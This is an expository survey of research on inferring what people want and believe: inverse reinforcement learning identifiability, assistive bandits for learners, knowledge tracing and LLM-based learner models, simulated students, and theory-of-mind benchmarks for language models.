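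A simpler example shows which further choices would help. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever the cost of doing so is below 10. If she thinks it will rain with probability p, and getting wet would cost her L, it makes sense to carry the umbrella whenever

cost < p × L

A probability of 0.2 and a loss of 50 give a threshold of 10, and so do a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 20. Both explanations fit every choice she makes about the umbrella, whatever value the cost takes. Occasional random mistakes would not help an observer tell them apart, because under the Boltzmann rule the probability of a mistake also depends only on the difference between p × L and the cost. The example of the woman in the shower had a similar problem, since mishearing the keys and misnaming their location produced the same answers. The problem also arises when people rate an AI system's work, because a rating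 depends both on what they value and on what they think the system did.

A bet on rain separates the two explanations. If a ticket pays £1 when it rains and nothing otherwise, she will pay up to 20p for it if she thinks the probability of rain is 0.2, and up to 50p if she thinks it is 0.5. The observer can therefore infer p from the most she will pay, then calculate L from the umbrella threshold.

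Her reaction to a forecast of rain would also distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose she thinks such a forecast is four times as likely on wet days as on dry ones. If she started with a probability of rain of 0.2, hearing the forecast would raise it to 0.5 and raise her threshold for carrying the umbrella from 10 to 25. If she started at 0.5, the probability would rise to 0.8 and the threshold only to 16. After the forecast, she would carry the umbrella at a cost of 20 only if she had started out thinking rain unlikely and getting wet very unpleasant.

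Both tests assume that money is worth as much to her on wet days as on dry ones. If she has to take taxis when it rains, an extra pound may matter more to her then. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Let m be the value of a pound to her on a wet day divided by its value on a dry day. For small sums, the highest price q that she will pay for the £1 ticket satisfies

q / (1 − q) = m × p / (1 − p)

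Suppose one person thinks rain has a probability of 0.2, but a pound is worth four times as much to her when it rains. She will pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, just like someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values money equally in all weather. If each of them would pay £20 on a wet day to avoid a soaking, each will also carry an umbrella whenever it costs less than £10. A forecast that multiplies the odds of rain by four doesn't separate them, because it raises both prices to 80p. Before the forecast, a choice between the ticket and a spin of a prize wheel doesn't separate them either, because both would consider the ticket as good as a wheel that pays £1 half the time.

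If the probability of rain is 0.2, one of these people is right and the other could save effort by checking the forecast. An observer who sees only their umbrellas and bets can't tell which is which. The experimenter could pay out the winnings a month later, when today's weather should no longer affect how much they value a pound, but this assumes that they won't borrow against the winnings. The experimenter could also ask them how likely they think rain is, which assumes that they will answer truthfully.

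### When varied situations are enough

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that behaviour does reveal rewards under stronger assumptions. They assume that a person acts optimally and that an experimenter can change how actions lead from one state to another. If a woman always goes from the hall to the kitchen, she may like the kitchen or the balcony beyond it. Locking the balcony door would help to show which. If the experimenter can make any change of this kind, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward function as fully as possible. If only certain environments are available, repeatedly choosing the most informative one is close to the best strategy.

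Some harmless ambiguity always remains, because changing the unit and starting point of the rewards does not change behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh must also exclude people who are indifferent to everything, since any behaviour would be optimal for them.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, allow random variation in people's choices, following a form of the Boltzmann rule that takes future rewards into account. In a single environment, even perfect knowledge of the policy leaves many possible rewards:

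R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here λ sets how random the choices are, γ discounts the future, and v(s) is the total value that the person expects from state s onwards. The observer may choose v freely, and each choice gives a different reward function that explains the same policy. For example, with three states and two actions, there are six unknown rewards. The probabilities of the two actions in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only three independent numbers, which leaves three values undetermined.

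It is hard to tell from a person's choices whether they enjoy something now or value what it will lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments removes this ambiguity, apart from a constant added to every reward. Observing choices made with the same rewards but two different discount rates also removes it.

Neither result contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because both fix the planner in advance. They also assume that the person knows how each environment works. If nobody has told the woman that the balcony door is locked, she will go to the kitchen anyway, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that she likes the kitchen. An observer has to know whether a person noticed a change in their surroundings before using that change as evidence.

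### When the model of the person is wrong

People never exactly satisfy the assumptions behind such results. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far someone's behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the inferred rewards become wrong. They do this for three standard models: perfectly optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice, and the variant that Cao and colleagues use.

If an observer assumes the wrong β, every inferred difference between rewards becomes too large or too small by the same factor, but their order stays the same. A wrong assumption about how delay reduces value can reverse the order. Suppose a woman values a cup of tea now at 1 and a slice of cake now at 2, but an hour's wait makes anything worth only 40% as much to her. Offered tea now or cake in an hour, she compares 1 with 0.8, and at β = 1 she chooses the tea about 55% of the time. An observer who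 knows the value of the tea, but assumes that an hour's wait reduces value by only 10%, will calculate that the cake is worth 0.89 to her and wrongly conclude that she prefers tea to cake.

Such errors are likely in practice. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, and Skalse and Abate point to extensive evidence against both assumptions. They also cite a 2021 empirical study in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

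They also cite a 2020 study that found that being wrong about which options a person has can be catastrophic. An assistant makes this mistake if it treats taking the keys from the hook as one of the woman's options when she doesn't know they are there.

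## People who are still learning

Most methods for inferring what someone wants assume that she already knows what she wants. Suppose the woman with the keys has moved to a new neighbourhood and is trying out its cafés. In her first week she goes to a different one each day, which is poor evidence of where she will go a year later. If an assistant books her table, it determines which coffee she tastes and therefore what she learns about her own preferences. Her later choices then partly reflect the assistant's earlier bookings.

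### Helping someone who does not yet know what she wants

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, turn this situation into a mathematical problem. A multi-armed bandit takes its name from a row of slot machines. Each arm pays out at a rate the player doesn't know, so she has to balance trying new arms against pulling the best one so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

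1. The person asks for an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards they gave.
2. The robot pulls an arm, which may differ from the one she asked for.
3. The person sees which arm it pulled and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

The measure of success is regret, the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm:

regret = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is that of the arm pulled in round t.

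If the person already knows which arm is best and only occasionally asks for the wrong one, the robot can easily help her by pulling the arm she has requested most often. If she asks for the better of two arms 80% of the time, the paper's bound limits the expected total loss to that of five wrong pulls, however long the game lasts.

The same robot can fail with a learner. Suppose her usual café is good on half of her visits, and a new one would be good on 70%. She tries the new one once, then always goes wherever her average experience has been better. If her first coffee there is bad, which happens 30% of the time, she never goes back. A robot that counts her choices will keep booking the usual café and grow more confident that she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that this pairing of learner and robot can lose reward at a steady rate forever. More data does not correct the error, because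 each of her choices limits what she experiences next.

A different robot avoids this trap as long as the person most often asks for whichever arm has the best average so far. It keeps trying every arm, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the one she has requested most. The trials give her a fair impression of each arm, so the best arm eventually becomes her most common request, and the average loss per round falls to zero. In the example, the assistant would occasionally book the café she had given up on.

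Chan and colleagues then simulated people who used various learning strategies in 50-round games with four arms. They trained one robot for each strategy and another for a person who already knows which arm is best. The table shows how much each kind of help changed the total reward.

| Person's strategy | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes she knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
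| Stay after a reward, switch after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Choose each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favour arms that might turn out to be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that assumed they knew what they wanted than with no help. The robot with the right model also slightly hurt the near-optimal player, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. Recognising that someone is learning is not always enough, because the robot may assume the wrong learning strategy. The learner in the first row lost about 2.2 points with a robot trained for the strategy in the third or fourth row.

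The person who asks for the same arm after a reward and a different one after none plays badly alone, because she leaves good arms after a single disappointment. But her requests reveal whether each pull gave a reward, so the robot can use them as evidence instead of simply following them, and choose as well as if it had seen the rewards. Chan and colleagues prove that this pair can match the best possible player. In the simulations, the pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

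A person's skill alone therefore predicts poorly how well she will do with help, because the robot also has to learn from her requests which arm is best. To identify the best of N arms with an error probability of at most f, it needs at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information from those requests. With 16 arms and a maximum error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. Across 12 strategies, those that revealed more of this information in the first five rounds tended to have lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82).

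The staying-and-switching strategy is less useful when the robot must let her pull the arm herself to learn what she would choose. In that version of the game, the trained robot first tried the arms for her, then watched what she chose, and then pulled the arm it estimated was best. No real people took part in these experiments, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies are simpler than the ones people use.

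### Teaching by changing what someone experiences

As people practise steering a robot, their internal models of it change, including how quickly they expect it to respond. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Ran Tian and colleagues estimate these changes from people's behaviour. Because the robot's actions affect what a person sees, the robot can plan actions that change her internal model, just as it plans actions that move an object.

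A neural network predicts how each new observation will change the person's internal model. The method fits this network to people's recorded actions, just as the Lunar Lander study fitted a fixed internal model. Finding the best action for every possible belief would take too much computation, so Tian and colleagues approximate the physics with linear equations and the person's costs with quadratic ones. They can then calculate the best action with a formula.

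In the teaching experiments, the robot executes the average of the person's command and its own. Its reward in each step is

−‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ_H is the person's internal model, θ* is the true one, u_H is her command and u is the action carried out. The robot therefore does best by correcting her beliefs while changing her commands as little as possible.

The first tests used simulated people who were learning to control a lunar lander or a robot arm with a faulty motor. Their beliefs became accurate much faster with the teaching robot than when they practised alone or when the robot disturbed their commands at random. In three of four cases, the robot stopped intervening once their beliefs were accurate enough. It kept intervening in the fourth because the arm operator ignored small errors and learned nothing from them.

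In another simulation, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot is rewarded for finishing the task with little intervention, but not specifically for changing her mind. It still pushes hard towards the tray with room at first, because she will then adopt that goal and need less help later. A robot that treats her goal as fixed pushes too weakly to change it, and eventually gives up and follows her commands. The designers assumed that the robot knew which tray was right. If it were wrong, the same planning would lead her to adopt the wrong goal.

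Tian and colleagues also tested the teaching method on real people, who used finger gestures to guide a robot arm around four points on a table. The arm drifted in one direction. The researchers fitted the learning model to data from 12 people. Another 10 people practised both with and without teaching, with a different drift each time. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first to make it easier to notice. Participants' commands were closer to the best possible ones with teaching than without it (p = 0.001). The sample was small, and all the participants had a technical background. The researchers measured commands rather than beliefs, so participants may have learned to compensate for the drift without understanding it.

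### Estimating what a pupil knows

Tutoring programs have tracked pupils' changing knowledge for decades. In 1994, Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which treats each skill as either mastered or not. It uses four probabilities: that the pupil has already mastered the skill, that someone who has mastered it will slip, that someone who hasn't will guess correctly, and that the pupil will learn it at any given practice opportunity.

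Suppose a tutor puts a pupil's mastery of adding fractions at 0.40, with a slip probability of 0.10, a guess probability of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. The pupil then answers a question correctly. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of mastery is

mastery × (1 − slip) / [mastery × (1 − slip) + (1 − mastery) × guess]

= 0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

The pupil may also have learned the skill from this practice, which raises the estimate to

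0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79

A wrong answer would have lowered it to about 0.08, and the chance of learning would then have raised it to about 0.22.

In the loop from observation to belief to action, mastery stands in for the pupil's belief, and slips and guesses are noise in how the pupil acts on it. The tutor doesn't model what the pupil observes, so it uses the same learning rate whether the pupil followed the explanation or was looking out of the window. It therefore can't distinguish a pupil who missed the lesson from one who heard it and misunderstood.

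The estimates also depend on individual pupils' records, because different parameter values can produce the same average scores. For example, a class with an initial mastery of 0.40 and a guess probability of 0.20 will have the same average on every question as a class with an initial mastery of 0.50 and a guess probability of 0.06, if slips and learning are the same. Both classes will get 48% of first questions and 54% of second questions right. However, 36% of pupils in the first class will get both of the first two questions right, compared with 41% in the second.

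Reducing every answer to right or wrong also discards information about what the pupil believes. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that needs ¾ cup of chili powder per batch. Pupils are asked how many batches 9 cups will make. The answer is 12, but one pupil writes 27 and another writes 1/12. The first seems to have multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the denominator, and the second seems to have divided ¾ by 9 instead of 9 by ¾. They need different explanations, but Bayesian Knowledge Tracing treats both answers simply as wrong.

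Later methods replace the four numbers with a neural network trained on many pupils' answers. The network usually predicts answers better, but it is harder to see what it has inferred about a pupil.

### Language models as learner models

A language model can read the questions and the pupil's wrong answers, so it might recognise misconceptions that older methods miss. Learner models are usually tested on whether they predict the pupil's next answer, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) argues that language models should have to pass the same test.

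Older and smaller language models have done poorly. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used about 450,000 answers to maths problems by 7,981 pupils. It measured how often a model gives a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one, where guessing scores 0.5. A small neural network for knowledge tracing scored 0.83, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 0.69, or 0.77 after further training on pupils' answers. The language model also sometimes lowered its estimate of a skill after a correct answer, or raised it after a wrong one. However, it saw only question numbers, skill names and whether each answer was right, so it could not use the wording of the questions.

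In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) did supply the wording when they tested models on 64,000 answers by 1,600 pupils on an online learning platform.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge-tracing models | 71.8–72.8% |
| Llama 1B, trained on pupils' answers | 71.0% |
| Simple baseline that ignores the individual pupil | 66.5% |
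| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% |
| Llama 1B, untrained | 33.5% |

The last score is low partly because the untrained Llama often failed to answer in the required format. The specialised models would also cost less than $2 a year to run for 100,000 pupils, compared with $1,230 or more for the language models. But all the language models here were small or inexpensive, and training closed most of the gap even for a very small model.

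Worden and colleagues collected 1.7 million answers from 5,000 pupils, with the full text of the questions and what each pupil wrote. They tested four larger open-weight models on a sample in which 51.3% of answers were correct. The models correctly predicted whether pupils would answer correctly 52.3% to 56.2% of the time, and did no better with 400 earlier answers than with 50. They also predicted too many correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B made the right prediction for 85.4% of correct answers but only 12.6% of incorrect ones, so a tutor relying on it would miss most of the pupils about to answer incorrectly. For wrong answers, the models predicted exactly what the pupil wrote at most 13.5% of the time.

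Newer models do better. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) uses one language model to write a short summary of what a pupil knows and misunderstands, and another to predict the pupil's answers from the summary alone. A teacher can read, correct or add to the summary. The method assumes that the pupil's knowledge stays constant over the period it covers, so it does not model learning itself. Because of this assumption, the researchers used single sessions with only short breaks between questions.

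With simulated pupils, the researchers could compare each summary with the truth. One pupil couldn't divide, forgot to carry when adding, and made mistakes with negative numbers and with the number 6. GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers correctly when given a correct summary and 80% when using its own, so most of the difficulty lay in working out what the pupil knew. GPT-5 reached 87% with its own summaries. It also detected more misconceptions than the other models and invented fewer, but GPT-5 itself judged this and may have favoured its own summaries.

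On real pupils, Berthon and van der Schaar found that GPT-5 rivalled the best of 14 specialised methods without any training on pupils' answers. But this was a fairly easy standard to meet. On data from the learning platform Eedi, GPT-5 predicted 68% of answers correctly from its summaries and 71% from the full record. Pupils got about 68% of the answers in the dataset right, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well as using the summaries. The dataset also had only 623 pupils, and specialised methods need a lot of data to do well.

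### Simulated students

A learner model that responds to explanations could stand in for a pupil while developers build a tutoring system. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, built such models for 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths pupils. For each subject, they first trained a small language model on records from many students, which taught it common mistakes. They then trained a separate copy on each individual's records.

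The simulators had to reproduce what the real student did and then correct a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance. Yang and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which received the student's profile in a prompt.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chess move as the player | 21.6% | 23.2% | 51.5% |
| Same maths answer as the pupil | 51.2% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
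| Similar errors in English (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Corrected chess move after guidance | 76.6% | 71.9% | 90.7% |
| Corrected maths answer after guidance | 69.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |

GPT-5.4 was ten percentage points better than GPT-4o at predicting maths answers and came close to the specially trained simulators. It was barely better at predicting chess moves, where the chess model Maia-2 scored 45.4%. The advantage of specialised training therefore depends on the subject as well as on the language model. These comparisons include no model newer than GPT-5.4, so they may understate what current models can do.

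The scores after guidance need more caution. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance, and the simulator scored a point if it then gave the correct answer, with no record of what the real student would have done. A simulator that understood every explanation immediately would get a perfect score, although few real students learn that way. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a simulated student should change an answer only if the feedback addresses the misconception behind it. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) explicitly limits how much of the tutor's support its simulated learners take up, which is one way to represent what Bayesian Knowledge Tracing leaves out.

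Yang and colleagues also used a simulator to train a chess tutor, rewarding guidance that led the simulated student to a better move. Chess players judged 90.5% of this tutor's responses free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before the training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. They also rated its teaching higher (3.31 out of 5, against 2.99 and 3.08). However, the simulated student may account for only part of the improvement, because the reward also penalised false statements about the board and favoured a particular teaching style, while the reward for the GPT-5.4 version did neither. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the guidance helped people play better chess.

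### Whether tutors use what they infer

An accurate estimate of a learner's knowledge helps only if it changes what the tutor does. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutoring systems based on language models. Only 20 of the systems kept an explicit estimate of what the learner knew or needed, and 14 of those used it to choose what to do next. Ten of the 88 studies measured whether people learned anything, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

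Including an estimate in a tutor's prompt may not affect the response. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment by Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou that started from 75 situations recorded in a real tutoring system. Borchers and Shou made five more versions of each situation, removing a different piece of information each time, such as the pupil's incorrect steps or the skills involved. Across 1,350 responses from GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, only removing the incorrect steps clearly changed the guidance. These models are now old, but the same method would work on newer ones.

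Adak and colleagues conclude that tutors based on language models can improve learning, depending on how the tutors teach and how much pupils engage with them. In one case they describe, Angel Chung and colleagues ran a tutor in high schools for five months and used pupils' interactions with it to adjust the difficulty of their practice problems. These pupils did better on a final exam, taken without the tutor, than pupils who worked through the problems in a fixed order.

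## How well language models track what people see and believe

A language model that reads the story of the moved keys can go wrong at three points. It may misjudge whether the woman saw her flatmate move them. It may judge that correctly but wrongly infer that she believes they are on the hook. Or it may infer her belief correctly but still predict that she will walk to the hook. Asking only where she will look doesn't show which mistake the model made, so several research groups now test the steps separately.

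### Early passes and small alterations

In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on false-belief tasks, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged without anyone training the models for it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the study, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

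Tomer Ullman answered the same year by making small changes to such tasks. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. GPT-3.5 passed this version, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, it did not recognise that the person could see the popcorn. *ToMBench* (2024) compares this kind of success to that of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' cues. Natalie Shapira and colleagues also refer to Clever Hans in the title of their 2024 stress test.

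Both sides could be right about the models they tested, because success on standard stories doesn't guarantee success on altered ones. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on tests of false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony. By 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues were using a program to generate stories that would expose models' weaknesses.

### Who saw what

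*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models track what people perceive, separately from what people believe. The researchers took two existing collections, ToMi (short stories about objects that people move between containers) and FANToM (conversations that people join and leave), and labelled every sentence with the people who perceived it. In one conversation, Gianna leaves to change her clothes, Sara asks Javier whether he has ever tried training Bruno, and Gianna later returns. A model has to list who heard each remark, and it should leave Gianna off the list for the question about Bruno.

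Eight models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 78% on ToMi and 93% on FANToM. They did about as well in stories that led to a false belief as in stories that didn't. But both collections use a very simple rule for who observes what. Everyone in a room sees everything that happens there, and everyone in a conversation hears every remark. A model that has learned this rule doesn't have to work out, for example, whether someone in a bathroom would hear keys being hung on a hook.

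Pictures make it harder to infer what a person sees. Psychologists distinguish Level 1 perspective-taking, judging whether someone can see a thing, from Level 2, judging how it looks to them. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed four OpenAI models a room from above, with a person in it and a symbol on the floor. The models had to judge whether the person could see the symbol (Level 1) and which symbol the person saw (Level 2), since a 6 looks like a 9 from the other side.

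The reasoning model o4-mini answered 98–99% of Level 1 questions about visibility correctly when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, and 81–83% at angles in between. The hardest questions were about two symbols in front of the person, such as which one the person saw on their left. The larger reasoning model o3 answered 77% of these correctly when the two viewpoints nearly matched, but only 31%, about chance, when they were nearly opposite. The models also had trouble telling which way the figure was facing, so Prunty and colleagues drew an arrow to help them. Some of the remaining errors may still come from misperceiving the image rather than from failing to consider another viewpoint.

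To separate the two, they also gave the models a task in both pictures and text. A "director" stands behind a grid of shelves, some of which have opaque backs, and asks for an object such as the smallest star. The model should ignore any smaller star that the director can't see. The models were more accurate in text, but their pattern of errors was similar. The models had particular trouble when the director used "left" and "right" from his own point of view.

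In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 103 models a photo of a toy monkey sitting behind a card printed with "81" and asked what the monkey sees on the card. The models averaged 9%, where guessing would score 25%. About three-quarters of their answers described the card as it looks from the camera's position.

The answer key is doubtful, though, because it expects the text to be turned upside down, so that "pond" becomes "puod". The card in the photographs stands upright, so a monkey behind it would see the blank back or, if the card were transparent, a mirror image. The expected answer would be correct if the card lay flat on a table between two viewers. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the models can take another's perspective. The tests by Prunty and colleagues are better evidence of a weakness, but they include no model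 newer than o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025.

### What they therefore believe

Inferring what a character believes should be easy once it is clear who saw what. Jung and colleagues tested this by giving models the story and a correct list of who perceived what, then asking the usual questions, such as where Sally will look for her marble. They also tried deleting from the story everything that the character in question had missed. The table shows the share of correct answers on ToMi stories in which a character holds a false belief.

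| Model | Story with list of perceivers | Unseen events deleted as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 99% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61% | 97% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 98% |

The models had all the information they needed in both conditions, so their difficulty was in ignoring what the character didn't know. However, deleting the events the character didn't see lowered the accuracy of four of the five models in stories without a false belief, and an assistant doesn't know in advance whether a situation involves one.

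Jung and colleagues turned this finding into a method called PercepToM, in which the model lists who perceived each piece of information and a simple text-matching program deletes what the character missed. They tested it on FANToM conversations with a false belief, where a model scores only if it answers five related questions correctly. PercepToM raised GPT-4o's score from 2% to 57%, while asking the model to think step by step raised it only to 24%.

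An earlier method, SimToM, prompts a model to adopt the character's perspective before answering. Jung and colleagues object that its prompts contain hints written for particular benchmarks, such as a list of the events that a character in ToMi should know about.

A model can also give a correct answer while being wrong about who believes what. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see her move it, so he should think she still believes it is in the box.

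*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asks models to list every relevant belief of every character in 895 short stories. It scores each list against a reference list using F₁, which is high only if the model recovers most of the reference beliefs and adds few others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62 out of 100. Models recovered plain facts about the story more reliably than the beliefs of particular characters.

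In a second task, Bawatneh and colleagues gave models the reference beliefs and asked them to label each one in several ways, including whether the information was private, shared or public. Accuracy on that label ranged from 56% to 75%, well below accuracy on most others. They also found that some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but treated an absent character as knowing what had happened.

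The comparison between kinds of belief is more trustworthy than the absolute scores, which depend on the reference lists and the judge. The score of 62 therefore does not mean that models get 38% of beliefs wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 73 when compared with lists that people had written for 21 other stories. GPT-5 decided which beliefs matched, and agreed with human judges 88% of the time. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-5 as judge, the scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

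Test stories usually follow a character through one change. Cuzzolin describes DynToM, a benchmark that tests whether models can track mental states across a series of connected scenes. Models averaged 44.7% below people and had the most trouble with how the states changed. An assistant faces a similar task, because a person forms and revises many beliefs in a day.

An assistant also has to track the beliefs of the person it is talking to. If a user says "I believe my keys are in the drawer" and then asks whether she believes this, the answer is yes, even if the assistant has information showing that the keys are on a hook. A model that answers "no" has confused her belief with the truth. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tests for this confusion with separate questions about the user's beliefs and other people's, covering both true and false beliefs.

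A model with a general understanding of beliefs should apply the same reasoning in different settings. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) compared GPT-4o's inferences in a setting about containers with its inferences in one about films. Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well between the two settings (0.78), but its inferences about desires, and about beliefs and desires together, did not. The paper tested one older model, but the result matters because an assistant usually has to infer beliefs and desires at the same time.

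### What they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use what they infer about a person's mind to predict and judge that person's actions. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, the crisps inside a can of Pringles have gone mouldy, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket till. Models are asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

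| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When prompted to reason step by step, it gave the same answer. Its reasoning covered how dangerous the snake was but not how the neighbour could know about it.

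The near-perfect scores in the first column may overstate the models' understanding. In every SimpleToM story the character is unaware of the problem, so a model that always answered "not aware" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 92% on these questions, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62%, which suggests that a tendency to give one answer can affect the score more than understanding does. Some of the gap between the columns could therefore come from inflated scores in the first.

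The models make real mistakes about behaviour, but reminders reduce them. When Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% at predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% at judging whether it was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, but still judged only 42% of the actions correctly. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped. The models could often use the fact that a character was unaware when reminded of it, but did not do so unprompted.

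Later work supports this reading. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, which recognised 99% of the mental states but predicted only 29% of the behaviour. A reminder raised the second figure to 63%. Worked examples had a similar effect on the model's predictions, but its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26% to 14%. According to *DialToM* (2026), models show a similar gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour on RecToM, a separate benchmark.

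It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. The two best models on SimpleToM's behaviour questions both reason before answering, but GPT-5 also reasons first and did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally do no better on theory-of-mind tasks than similar models that answer directly. Answers that followed very long reasoning were more often wrong, and limiting the length of the reasoning improved the results.

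### Writing out what each person knows

These results suggest that a model should keep a separate record of what each person knows and answer from that record. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) built a system around such records. They want to prevent "perspective leakage", an error in which a model that has read the whole story answers from the true state of the world instead of from the character's belief.

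UserHarness follows the loop from the world to belief to action. It works without probabilities, so each person has one current belief about each thing:

1. The language model translates the story into a list of events, including who was present, what moved, and who said what to whom.
2. For each event, rules determine which people could observe it.
3. An observed change replaces a person's old belief, and an unobserved change leaves it alone. If the question is about what one person thinks another believes, the system keeps a separate record of that too.
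4. The person's goal and current belief determine what they do, and their action may change the world.
5. The system checks each possible answer against the resulting record, or trace, and rejects any answer that would require someone to know what they had not observed.

The model then looks for contradictions in the reasoning, and answers the question itself if the rules can't. In the keys case, the trace would show that the keys were in the drawer when the woman last saw them and that she was in the shower when they were moved, so she still believes they are in the drawer. An answer that she will look on the hook would fail the check.

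Qian and colleagues tested UserHarness on five benchmarks: BigToM, ToMi and MMToM-QA, which were mentioned earlier, plus Hi-ToM and MuMA-ToM. Hi-ToM contains questions about beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels deep, and MuMA-ToM contains questions about whether people are trying to help or hinder each other. With Claude Opus as its language model, UserHarness averaged 95.94%. The table shows its results with GPT-5.4 and the results of a version that uses only handwritten rules and no language model.

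| Collection | GPT-5.4 prompted directly | Rules only | GPT-5.4 with UserHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 79.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BigToM | 86.9% | 6.8% | 97.7% |
| *MMToM-QA* | 48.7% | 91.3% | 97.8% |
| MuMA-ToM | 75.7% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| Hi-ToM | 72.1% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Average | 72.6% | 75.6% | 95.6% |

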